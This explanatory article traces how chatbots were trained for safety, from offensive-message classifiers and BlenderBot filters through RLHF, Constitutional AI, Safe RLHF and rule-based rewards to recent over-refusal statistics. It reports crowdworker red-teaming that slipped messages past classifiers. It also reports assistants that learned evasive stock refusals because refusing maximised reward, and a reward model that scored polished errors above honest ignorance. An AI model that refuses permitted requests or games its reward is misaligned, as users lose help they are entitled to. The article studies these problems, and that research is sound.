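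In *On learning to summarize*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, the writer doubted that the reinforcement learning was worth keeping and wished for a way to train on the preferences directly, as DPO did three years later. The reinforcement learning was expensive. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy with PPO took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running 320 graphics processors for a day. OpenAI argued that a small model trained this way could outperform a much larger one trained by imitation, so the money was better spent on collecting feedback than on building a larger model.

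The labelling also took thousands of hours. The most important missing control is a model trained to imitate summaries that the same contractors wrote in the same number of hours, which Stiennon and colleagues decided would cost too much. Their imitation models therefore learned from whatever summaries Reddit users had typed under their posts, while the preference-trained models also learned from thousands of hours of careful, supervised work. The 18-point gap between 61% and 43% combines the benefit of learning from comparisons with the benefit of paying people to think hard about summaries, and the experiment can't separate the two. In 2021 OpenAI went on to summarise whole books, which took labellers too long even to read.

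## How were chatbots kept from unsafe replies before preference training?

Labellers who compare summaries always have to choose the best one, but researchers working on chatbot safety in the same years usually asked people to judge whether a single reply was acceptable. They needed these judgements because chatbots that learn from public conversations also learn to be abusive. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release, after users deliberately got it to post racist and sexist tweets.

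### What counts as unsafe

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) largely let their crowdworkers decide what counted as offensive. The team defined an offensive message as one the worker would not consider "ok to send in a friendly conversation" with a stranger they had just met online. Facebook AI Research, where the team worked, used the same definition in later studies.

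The definition covers both insults and agreement with an offensive user. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from BlenderBot, Facebook's 2020 chatbot. When a user mentioned going to the park to take people's things while they weren't looking, BlenderBot answered, "That sounds like a lot of fun."

Bad advice is harder to detect because it can be polite. Xu's team collected conversations about politics, religion, drugs, medical problems, and sex and dating. A classifier trained to recognise offensive language flagged only 9.6% of the messages. They therefore trained another classifier to recognise these topics, so that a bot could change the subject instead of, say, giving medical advice.

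Whether a reply is offensive can also depend on what came before it. In one conversation from the 2019 study, one person loves to cook, and the other cooks occasionally but prefers reading. The first replies, "reading the menu doesnt count". The remark is harmless on its own, but here it suggests that the other person reads nothing else. Showing a classifier the earlier messages raised its F-score (recall combined with precision) on such replies from 0.59 to 0.66. With the same extra text, a simpler classifier that averages its representations of all the words fell from 0.37 to 0.24.

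In *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) classified unsafe chatbot behaviour, focusing on context, and found that popular chatbots still had such problems.

### Training a classifier on its own mistakes

Dinan and colleagues started with a classifier built on BERT and trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, a tenth of which were offensive. Crowdworkers then tried to write offensive messages that the classifier would mark as safe. The researchers retrained the classifier on the successful messages and repeated the process. In later rounds, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the newest one. Three rounds produced 3,000 messages. For comparison, the team collected another 3,000 offensive messages from people who weren't trying to fool a classifier.

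About 18% of these ordinary offensive messages contained profanity, compared with 2.6% of the messages in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third. To fool the classifier, people used negation, figures of speech such as "snakes hiding in the grass", or insults that take some general knowledge to understand. The table gives F-scores on test messages held back from each collection.

| Training data | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary offensive messages | Messages written to fool a classifier |
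|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Wikipedia comments and ordinary offensive messages | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Wikipedia comments and messages written to fool a classifier | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

The original classifier scored zero by design, because the researchers kept only messages that had fooled it. The drop in the crowdworkers' average score, from 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round to 1.6 in the third, is better evidence that the classifier improved.

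Some of this robustness probably came from the classifier flagging text more readily. On Wikipedia comments, the share of its flags that were correct fell from 85% to 71%. It also remained weak at judging replies in context. When crowdworkers could attack it with replies in a conversation, their average rose again to 2.89, because they could imply something offensive without stating it.

### Filtering replies or retraining the bot

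A classifier only flags unsafe messages, so Xu and colleagues compared ways of using one to make BlenderBot safer. One method was a filter that checks both the user's message and the bot's draft reply. If either is flagged, the bot instead says "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" and suggests a topic chosen at random from a list of 1,087 safe ones.

The other approach was to train the bot itself to change the subject. The researchers ran the classifier over the training conversations and replaced a reply with a change of subject wherever the classifier flagged that reply or the message before it. This suits published models, because anyone who downloads a model can switch off a separate filter.

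Deleting the flagged conversations worked less well than replacing the replies in them, since a model trained without examples of abuse hasn't learned how to answer it. In tests on smaller models, an automatic check flagged 6.8% of replies after deletion, but only 0.2% when the researchers replaced the replies and gave these examples extra weight. Banning lists of offensive words did little, because BlenderBot could be offensive using ordinary words. Flagged replies fell from 10.0% to 9.1% or 7.9%, depending on the list.

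To test the bots, the team had crowdworkers chat with them for 14 turns and try to provoke unsafe replies. This produced 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and a third of those came from the bots. Crowdworkers were better at provoking unsafe replies after the researchers advised them to ask open questions about sensitive subjects instead of swearing.

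The researchers held back 180 of these conversations and had three people judge each system's next reply. Other people compared a modified and an unmodified BlenderBot in ordinary conversations and said which they would rather talk to for a long time.

| System | Acceptable replies under attack | Preferred to unmodified BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified BlenderBot | 55.0% | |
| Changes of subject trained in | 75.6% | 46% |
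| Filter, same classifier | 87.2% | 45% |
| Filter trained on the adversarial conversations | 94.4% | 47% |
| The same filter plus the topic filter | 96.6% | 51% |
| Topic filter alone | 73.3% | 37% |

Training the bot to be safe worked less well than filtering with the same classifier. A version that used a different classifier to prepare the training data reached 78.3%, still below the filters for offensive language. Only the topic filter, when used alone, made the bot significantly less engaging. It changed the subject in 8.0% of replies in friendly conversations, compared with 0.3% for the filter trained on adversarial conversations. The researchers could not explain why the drop in engagement disappeared when they combined the topic filter with another filter.

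The 94.4% somewhat overstates the filter's performance, because the filter had trained on conversations collected in the same way as the test. With 180 replies, chance alone could also shift the figure by about three points either way. A filter can improve a reply only by replacing it, so to raise the number of acceptable replies from 99 to 170, this one had to change the subject about 71 times or more. The filtered bot responded to the user who stole things in the park by proposing to talk about Cheetos. That reply is acceptable, which is all the test measured.

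Some unsafe replies still got through. When asked whether it had a least favourite country, the bot with the 94.4% filter replied, "I live in the U.S. and I hate it here." Xu and colleagues questioned whether even their safest system's 3.4% failure rate was low enough for public use.

### Toxicity as a reward

Reinforcement learning can also discourage unsafe replies during training. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh and colleagues (2019) gave a chatbot more reward when a classifier rated its messages as less toxic. They believed they were the first to use reinforcement learning for this purpose in open-ended conversation. Jaques and colleagues calculated the same reward in their 2020 work on learning from users' reactions.

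This classifier was trained on data from the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, a public competition based on the same Wikipedia comments that Dinan and colleagues had started with. Their crowdworkers nearly always got an offensive message past a classifier trained on those comments within two attempts, so a low toxicity score is weak evidence that a reply is safe. Using the score as a reward is riskier than using it as a filter, because training could push the bot towards rude remarks that the classifier misses.

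### Learning to apologise

Even a carefully filtered bot will sometimes offend someone, and its next reply can make things worse. *SaFeRDialogues* (Ung, Xu and Boureau, 2021) gives an example in which a remark about how well Labradors cook frightens the user, and BlenderBot responds that Labradors are the most popular breed of dog in the world.

The researchers took 7,049 excerpts from the adversarial conversations, each ending in an unsafe message. Crowdworkers wrote objections to these messages, and others wrote civil responses to the objections. 7,881 dialogues passed the checks that followed. The researchers trained BlenderBot on these dialogues together with ordinary conversations, so that it would not apologise all the time.

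Apologies rose from 19.2% of the bot's responses to objections before this training to about 90% afterwards. When people were asked which response was more likely to lead to a civil conversation, they chose the retrained bot's by 83% to 17% over the original's, and by 81% to 19% over that of a filtered version that changed the subject. Ung and colleagues report that the retrained bot was no less engaging.

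In one trial version, though, a quarter of the bot's replies in general conversation contained the word "sorry", and only 40% of those apologies were appropriate. The ordinary training conversations included short descriptions of the speakers, but the apology dialogues did not. The model had learned to treat a missing description as a cue to apologise, so the researchers removed the descriptions.

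The apologies were also somewhat hollow. The retrained bot told the user worried about Labradors that it would be more careful next time, but the training had only changed how it responded to complaints. For the bot to keep its promise, developers would have to train it on the complaint itself, much as Hancock and colleagues had done with users' corrections.

### Ratings against written objectives

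LaMDA, a family of Google chatbot models with up to 137 billion parameters, combined several of these methods. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) began with a written list of safety objectives, based on Google's principles about avoiding harm and unfair bias. Crowdworkers held 8,000 conversations with a LaMDA model. Some were natural, some touched on sensitive topics, and some were attempts to make the model violate the objectives. Three other crowdworkers then judged whether each reply violated each objective, answering yes, no or maybe. A reply counted as safe only if at least two of the three answered "no" for every objective.

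LaMDA used one network both to write replies and to judge them. Given a conversation, a reply and the name of a quality, such as safety, the network learned to predict the crowdworkers' rating. To answer a user, it generates several candidates and discards any whose predicted safety falls below a threshold. It then picks the remaining candidate with the highest value of

3 · P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

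Each P is the predicted probability that crowdworkers would say the reply has that quality. Suppose a bland reply has probabilities of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.1, and a livelier one has 0.85, 0.8 and 0.5. The bland reply scores 3.25 and the livelier one scores 3.85, so the user sees the second. The method is close to best-of-N sampling, with a safety check before the ranking.

The researchers also used the predicted ratings to choose good training examples. They kept 800,000 of 2.5 million conversational turns from the pretraining data and fine-tuned the model to write replies like those.

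Thoppilan and colleagues tested LaMDA's safety on 1,458 turns from held-out adversarial conversations. Making the pretrained model larger barely helped, since its training text contained both safe and unsafe examples to imitate. Fine-tuning improved safety significantly at all three model sizes, with less than 0.001% as much labelled data as pretraining text. The replies also became more sensible, specific and interesting, so there was no sign that fine-tuning made them less engaging. But LaMDA's replies were still well below crowdworkers' on safety, and the results don't separate the effect of the filter from that of the new training examples. The researchers also warn that most of the people attacking the model found common problems but missed rarer ones.

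### Choosing between acceptable replies

When people choose the better of two replies, one wins even if both are dangerous. The reward models that Stiennon and colleagues trained on such comparisons learned only differences between scores, so a high score did not prove that a summary was acceptable. LaMDA's replies were instead all rated against the same objectives, so developers could reject every candidate or set a stricter threshold for a more sensitive application.

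With a yes-or-no label, all safe replies count as equally good and all unsafe ones as equally bad. LaMDA's crowdworkers judged each safety objective separately, but the researchers merged their answers into one score. A mildly biased joke and dangerous medical advice could both get a 0. Thoppilan and colleagues call the merging a key limitation because it left little room to weight some objectives more than others.

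In one published conversation, a user asks LaMDA whether to buy shares in Ford. It suggests consulting a financial adviser and keeps refusing as the user insists. Explaining the risks might have been just as safe and more useful, but raters could not use the safety label to favour that reply. It would not necessarily have earned higher quality ratings either, since a reply can be sensible, specific and interesting without helping the user much. The researchers also set the weights for those ratings themselves. Later in 2022, DeepMind's Sparrow and Anthropic's assistants learned from comparisons of whole replies, which let people say directly that one acceptable answer was better than another.

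## What happened when crowdworkers' choices trained assistants to be helpful and harmless?

In 2021 the AI company Anthropic began collecting comparisons of whole replies to train an assistant that would attempt any task a user could describe in text. Two of its researchers, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, had worked on the 2017 experiments with games and simulated robots. Crowdworkers liked the resulting assistants, but early versions often dodged sensitive questions. Much of the later work on safety training has tried to correct this.

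### An assistant made from a prompt

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They acknowledged that these aims conflict when, for example, a user asks for help with something dangerous. Their first assistant was an ordinary pretrained model with a 4,600-word prompt placed before the user's message. The prompt contained 14 fictional conversations with a well-behaved assistant, and the model continued in the same character. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the model often avoided harmful behaviour.

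The prompt filled more than half of the 8,192 tokens that the model could read at once. The researchers therefore used context distillation, which trains a model to give the same next-token probabilities without the prompt as it did with it. But a prompt mainly teaches imitation, so a model can copy the tone of an honest assistant and still falsely imply that it can book a flight.

Askell and colleagues also tested when learning from preferences works better than imitation. Reward models were much better than models trained by imitation at picking the preferred option when the data had many grades of quality, as with the summaries from the 2020 project, but there was little difference when the data had only two labels, such as whether a program passes its tests. Preferences should therefore be most useful for safety if labellers see many grades of reply to a dangerous request, from terrible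 to excellent, but the labellers for Anthropic's next dataset seldom saw excellent ones.

### Two kinds of conversation

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two replies at each turn. The conversation continued from whichever reply the worker chose. In helpfulness conversations, workers asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In red-teaming conversations, they tried to get harmful output, such as a plan for a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply.

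The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They selected workers for the quality of their writing rather than for agreement with the researchers' choices. Workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. The researchers also discarded comparisons in which the worker expressed the weakest possible preference.

The data came in three tranches, as the models that wrote the replies improved.

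| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-N sampling, usually with N = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained by RLHF, updated roughly weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

Anthropic called the last portion of the data "online", but it retrained its models for each update, so the method was closer to the batch collection of the 2020 summarisation project. Nearly all the red-teaming comparisons came from the first and weakest model. As the assistants got better, workers kept choosing between their replies to ordinary requests but hardly ever between their replies to harmful ones.

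The team trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Each reward model first learned from public data, including posts from Stack Exchange and Reddit and vandalism that Wikipedia editors had reverted, so that it needed fewer of the crowdworkers' comparisons. The team then trained the policy with PPO on 137,000 prompts from the dataset and 369,000 that a language model had written. There was no separate stage of imitating human-written answers. The KL penalty was tiny, with a β of 0.001, so a policy that had drifted 100 nats from its starting point lost only 0.1 points of reward, and the researchers thought the penalty might have been unnecessary.

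### What the assistants gained

Crowdworkers preferred the assistants trained on human feedback to the context-distilled model, and they liked the one trained on all three tranches best. That model also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on helpfulness. They trained one model on the first tranche's 44,000 comparisons and another on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three tranches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. This is better evidence for collecting fresh labels than Ziegler and colleagues had in 2019, although it comes from one pair of training runs.

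The team also hired professional writers to compose ideal conversations. Crowdworkers preferred the helpful and harmless assistant's replies to the writers' 56% of the time. The researchers advised caution about this result, since many of the writers' questions were easy. In their own tests, the assistant insisted that five was greater than seven.

The effect on other tasks depended on model size. On seven standard benchmarks for knowledge, reasoning and language, models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters generally became less accurate after RLHF, a loss the researchers call an alignment tax. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models became more accurate when given no worked examples and stayed about as accurate when given some. TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, was an exception. The data may partly explain the tax, because nearly all the comparisons were between replies written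 by 52-billion-parameter models, and small models could not have written those replies.

RLHF also improved the large code models and made the small ones worse, even though the human feedback contained hardly any code. The original large code model, without RLHF, did slightly better still when given a suitable prompt, so RLHF had probably made the model better at following instructions rather than at programming.

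Honesty improved less reliably. Large models did better on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and the researchers had told workers that lying isn't helpful. But in one comparison, the reward model scored a polished explanation of US elections with subtle errors much higher than an admission of ignorance.

### Why refusing scored so well

A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting choices in the red-teaming data, and a model trained only on the red-teaming data did much worse than chance on the helpfulness comparisons. Scores that far below 50% mean each model had learned roughly the opposite of the other preference. This makes sense because a more complete answer is usually better when someone asks for a recipe but worse when someone asks how to make a bomb. A model trained on both kinds of data has to recognise the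 kind of request before it can apply the right standard.

Larger reward models were better at learning helpfulness and harmlessness together. Bai and colleagues varied the share of red-teaming data in a fixed total of 42,000 comparisons and found that the mixture affected larger models' accuracy less. In another test, they gave the red-teaming loss ten times the weight, and accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model but only 1.5% for the largest.

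Even so, many early assistants gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, and advised users to seek therapy if they expressed any displeasure. The researchers traced this to how they had collected the red-teaming data.

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house. One reply explains how to pick the lock, and the other says "I can't answer that." The worker marks the instructions as more harmful, so the reward model learns to score the refusal higher. An excellent reply might explain the objection and ask whether the neighbour needs help, but the early model seldom wrote such replies. Either way, the conversation continued from the lock-picking instructions, so by the second turn the worker was comparing replies in a conversation that already contained harmful advice.

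The reward model saw few comparisons between a blunt refusal and a thoughtful one, so it had little training to score the thoughtful one higher. A refusal therefore received close to the highest score the model gave.

Reinforcement learning then pushed the policy towards refusing, the easiest way to earn that score. The policy could refuse well enough by recognising a harmful request and repeating a stock sentence, whereas being helpful takes a different good answer each time. During training, its harmlessness scores rose to the top of the range found in the human data, while its helpfulness scores still had room to grow. More red-teaming comparisons of the same kind would not have helped, because they would have shown the policy more things to avoid but nothing better to do.

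The team partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. The policy then had fewer chances to earn reward by refusing, but it did not learn to refuse well. To teach that, the researchers recommended having workers choose the best reply to a harmful request. They hoped this would train a "hostage negotiator", their term for a model that explains its objection and tries to talk the user out of the plan. In early trials, some workers had found it confusing to provoke harmful replies and then reward the least harmful one.

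They also tried to detect harmful requests without training on any, by measuring how far the network's internal activations for a prompt lay from those for ordinary helpfulness prompts. A randomly chosen harmful prompt scored as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 85% of the time, and about 94% of the time when the detector was given ten harmful examples. Like the filters on BlenderBot, though, such a detector can only be used to determine when to refuse.

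### Rules for a chatbot with sources

DeepMind addressed the conflict by asking people two separate questions. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, to answer factual questions as a chatbot called Sparrow. Some raters chose the best of several replies. Others received one of 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", tried to make the chatbot break it, and then judged whether they had succeeded. DeepMind used the choices to train a reward model for general preference and the judgements to train a rule model to estimate the chance that a conversation broke any given rule.

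DeepMind got a better classifier by keeping its rules separate, whereas Google had merged LaMDA's safety objectives into one label. DeepMind trained a rule-by-rule model and a general safe-or-unsafe model on the same few hundred conversations. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, the rule-by-rule model ranked them correctly 85% of the time and the general model 77%. Raters who tried to make the assistant break a specific rule also found problems they would otherwise have overlooked, such as financial advice. Testing a general rule against harm was still useful, since in at least 19 of 566 such conversations raters found kinds of harm that the specific rules didn't cover.

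Sparrow's reinforcement learning reward added the preference score to the average of the rule scores. Training on preferences alone made people like the chatbot more but also made it break more rules. It broke rules least often when the researchers both used the rule scores and trained it on adversarial conversations.

To answer a user, Sparrow wrote eight candidate replies, four of them using results from Google Search, and chose the one with the highest value of

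σ( r − r̄ ) · (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

Here r is the reply's preference score, r̄ is the average preference score and each p is the predicted probability that the reply follows a particular rule. With 23 rules, a single likely violation lowers the score only slightly. For example, a reply with a preference score one point above average might be 90% likely to break one rule and certain to follow the rest. It would score 0.73 × 0.90, or 0.66, and beat a reply with an average preference score that is certain to follow every rule, which would score 0.50. In practice, a bad reply may well break several rules, which would lower its score further.

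When raters tried to make Sparrow break one of 18 rules, it did so in 8% of conversations. The rate varied widely between rules. Sparrow was no better than the researchers' baselines at avoiding stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest that it often found convincing web pages to support bad answers on these subjects. To protect raters from upsetting material, they had also collected less data on these rules, and many of the people choosing between replies had never seen the rules.

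Showing the search results helped raters check Sparrow's claims. When Sparrow gave evidence, they judged its answer plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time, compared with 61% for a version of Chinchilla that was only prompted and always searched. Because web pages can be wrong, the researchers also fact-checked 100 ordinary conversations and rated about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true.

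Reinforcement learning also made Sparrow more biased on questions about social groups where the right answer was "I don't know". Its average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 is balanced and 1 means always following the stereotype. Much of the increase seems to have come from the chatbot admitting ignorance less often and guessing in line with the stereotype, which it could do without any single answer breaking a rule.

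### Replacing the red-team labels with principles

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic set out to train an assistant that would never be evasive. They kept human comparisons for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with a language model's judgements, based on 16 written principles.

The researchers first gave harmful prompts to a model trained only to be helpful, which usually complied. They then told the model to criticise its own answer according to a randomly chosen principle and to rewrite it. In one example, the model first recommended a fictional app for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. In its revised answer, it called breaking in an invasion of privacy and warned of legal trouble. The researchers ran four rounds of criticism and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions together with ordinary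 helpful answers.

The red-teaming comparisons had rarely included refusals that gave reasons. This stage added many, so reinforcement learning had a better starting point than stock refusals.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote pairs of replies to the same prompts. Another language model judged each pair using one of the principles and gave a probability that each reply was the less harmful one. The researchers used these probabilities as labels, so the labels recorded how close each choice was. They combined them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model and continued with ordinary reinforcement learning.

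Crowdworkers judged the assistant trained partly on a model's labels more harmless than one trained entirely on human comparisons, and it lost little helpfulness. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues describe it as "virtually never evasive". For the test, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The other assistant had learned from older human comparisons, collected without that instruction. The two assistants therefore differed both in who supplied the labels and in whether those labels favoured evasion, so the test does not show that a model's labels are better than people's.

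Too much training produced a new kind of stock response. Some models scolded users, while others told nearly everyone who sent a harmful prompt that "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. If they had used human labels, they would have had to collect new comparisons to make this change.

### Limiting the harm

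Combining helpfulness and harmlessness into one reward means choosing the trade-off between them before training starts. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) let the trade-off change during training. Crowdworkers labelled a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked replies to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model, and the harmlessness rankings trained a second network, the cost model, which gives more harmful replies higher scores. Its loss has an extra term for the safety labels:

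−log σ( s · C(x, y) )

C is the cost, and s is +1 for a harmful reply and −1 for a safe one. This term pushes the cost of harmful replies above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. The cost therefore shows whether a reply is safe as well as how it compares with others.

The policy then maximises its average reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. It trains on the reward minus λ times the cost. λ rises when the average cost is above the limit, which penalises harm more heavily. It falls when the average cost is below the limit, so a policy that is already safe enough gains little by refusing more often.

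The Peking University team applied three rounds of this to Alpaca-7B, a small model that follows instructions. On the team's own test prompts, many of them designed to provoke harm, the share of harmful replies fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators' ratings imply that the trained model would beat the original in about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

The researchers also tried seven fixed weights for the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but neither matched the adaptive method. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, judged this comparison instead of human raters.

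A limit on the average still allows some very bad replies. If nine replies have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to meet the limit but settled for the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee more. They also tested only single exchanges, while Anthropic's and DeepMind's attackers could build up to a harmful request over several turns.

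### Spelling out a good refusal

Crowdworkers can't reward the right kind of refusal if their instructions don't describe it. In one experiment at OpenAI, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) put the instructions into the reward instead, so that changing them would not require new human comparisons.

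The work started with a written policy that assigned each kind of request one of three responses. Some requests called for a short apology and a refusal. Others, such as requests for methods of self-harm, called for a refusal that acknowledged the user's feelings. The rest called for an answer, even on an unpleasant subject, such as whether a text counted as hate speech.

A language model then checked each reply against simple statements, such as "contains a short apology", "uses judgmental language" or "complies with the request". The total reward was

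r(x, y) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where r comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness and each φ is a number based on the grader's answers, such as the probability that a statement is true. The researchers chose the weights so that ideal replies ranked above flawed ones and flawed ones above unacceptable ones. Since the weights and statements depended on the kind of request, "I can't help with that" could gain reward for a request for criminal advice and lose it for a harmless question.

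The team labelled only 518 replies by hand, to tune the grader's instructions. The largest grader was 93.6% accurate at checking the statements, and the smallest was 43.8% accurate.

Mu and colleagues combined safety and usefulness into a single F-score out of 100. Their model, trained with rules, scored 97.1, compared with 95.8 for a model trained only to be helpful and 91.7 for one trained on human safety feedback. The human-feedback model was about as safe as the rule-trained one but refused many more harmless requests. Such refusals lower the F-score, so even a model that never gave an unsafe reply would score only 91.7 if it was suitably helpful about 85% of the time.

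The experiment covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The method also depends on whether a company can write down what it wants, and it is easier to describe the form a refusal should take than what makes a conversation good.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Some requests are hard to classify as ones a model should answer or refuse. Someone who asks how burglars defeat a certain lock may want to rob a house or to buy a better lock. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, argues that training should be based on whether the answer is safe rather than on a guess about the user's intention. A model could explain which locks are weak without giving instructions for opening one.

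In this method, the model first learns by supervised fine-tuning to reason about written safety policies. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe answers in proportion to the harm they could do. It also rewards the model for helping directly, by doing the task, or indirectly, for example by suggesting a safe alternative. A flat refusal is safe but earns little for helpfulness.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5, trained this way, was safer than the earlier o3 on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. Its remaining failures were less severe, and it was considerably more helpful. GPT-5 differed from o3 in many ways besides its safety training, so the paper's controlled experiments, which also found these improvements, are better evidence for the method.

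Other researchers have tried to improve the refusals themselves. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that adds explanations and constructive suggestions without changing the decision to refuse.

### Over-refusal in recent models

Developers now report both kinds of failure in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's figures suggest that its models now have little trouble with obviously harmful requests in a single message. The 2025 *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of them, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. Opus 4.5 reached 99.78%, according to a review on LessWrong, *claude opus 4 5 model card alignment and safety*.

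The same review found that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Most of these refusals involved chemical weapons, cybersecurity or human trafficking, where an innocent question can closely resemble a dangerous one.

Anthropic's 2026 cards show that the trade-off has not disappeared. Anthropic reports that in tests of its programming tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Claude Opus 5 did better on both counts, according to Anthropic, keeping a high rate of harmless responses and one of the lowest rates of over-refusal of any recent model. However, in some conversations about reducing the risks of a dangerous activity, its answers were longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted.

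These are a developer's tests of its own models, and they don't cover every reason a user might be refused. Anthropic also runs separate classifiers alongside its models, much as Facebook put filters around BlenderBot. Anthropic set the classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 cautiously because the model was more capable at cybersecurity. They blocked fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5's had at launch, but the company expected them to keep blocking some.

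## How far can the human judgements be trusted?

Every reward model in these experiments learned from people's choices, and people who saw the same outputs often chose differently. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but the reward model learns any habit that most labellers share.

### How often people agreed

Raw agreement rates are hard to compare across studies. Two people who choose at random agree half the time when they have two options, but only a quarter of the time when they have four. A standard correction is

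corrected agreement = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance. The result is 0 for random choices and 1 for perfect agreement. If both people know the answer in some cases and guess in the rest, it gives the share of cases in which they know.

The table gives raw rates, with corrected ones in brackets.

| Task | Options | Researchers with each other | Researchers with labellers | Labellers with each other |
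|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive text, 2019 | 4 | 62% (0.49) | 44% (0.25) | 38% (0.17) |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | 4 | 61% (0.48) | 38% (0.17) | 46% (0.28) |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | 2 | 73% (0.46) | 77% (0.54) | 72% (0.44) |
| Assistant replies, 2022 | 2 | – | 63% (0.26) | – |

The 2019 figures come from the appendix to the paper by Ziegler and colleagues, who had two researchers answer 100 questions that five labellers had already answered. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the rates of agreement between researchers and labellers, but the appendix gives them as the rates at which labellers agreed with each other.

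On Reddit summaries, the researchers' corrected agreement with each other was almost the same in 2019 and 2020, so the task was probably about as ambiguous in both years. But the labellers' corrected agreement with the researchers rose from 0.17 to 0.54. This rise fits the switch to hourly pay, training and regular feedback.

The pairs that people judged also differed in difficulty. Stiennon and colleagues measured the 73% and 77% only on pairs of summaries from their smaller imitation model, and left out any pair that either person had called a tie. Over all the training comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same model trained by reinforcement learning, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, which compared an imitation model's summary with a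 Reddit user's. After correction for chance, agreement between researchers ranged from 0.30 to 0.60 within this one study.

The corrected scores for four options and two also aren't directly comparable, because picking the best of four takes finer judgement. If quality follows a bell curve, the best two of four summaries are on average 0.73 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.13 for two random summaries. If people's errors follow a bell curve too, a corrected score of 0.17 with four options is equivalent to about 0.22 with two. That is still far below 0.54, so the change of format can't explain most of the improvement.

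Even careful people disagree when a summary is good in one way and bad in another. Stiennon and colleagues give the example of two summaries of a post by a woman who dreads shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law because her own mother left when she was 14. One summary covered her worries about the dresses and her bridal party, but also said she was unsure whether to try dresses on, which she had not written. The other said only that she expected to cry and offend her mother-in-law, which was true but left out much of the post. Labellers preferred the first summary by four to three.

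The researchers agreed about 95% of the time after discussing a comparison with each other. People may often have missed something that a colleague could point out, though colleagues can also persuade each other to change their minds.

### What noisy labels do to a reward model

Suppose 90% of careful readers would prefer summary A to summary B, but labellers mistakenly record the opposite choice 15% of the time. A wins 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 78% of the labels. A reward model fitted to those labels gives A a lead of 1.27 points instead of 2.20. It still ranks A first, but the KL penalty is now larger relative to that lead, so a policy trained with the same β moves less from its starting model. Mistakes at this rate also shrink every difference in preference by 30%, so researchers need about twice as many labels to detect a small one.

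Stiennon and colleagues found that labels given with low confidence were less useful for training the reward model than confident ones, but that including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping the labellers who agreed least with others did not help either.

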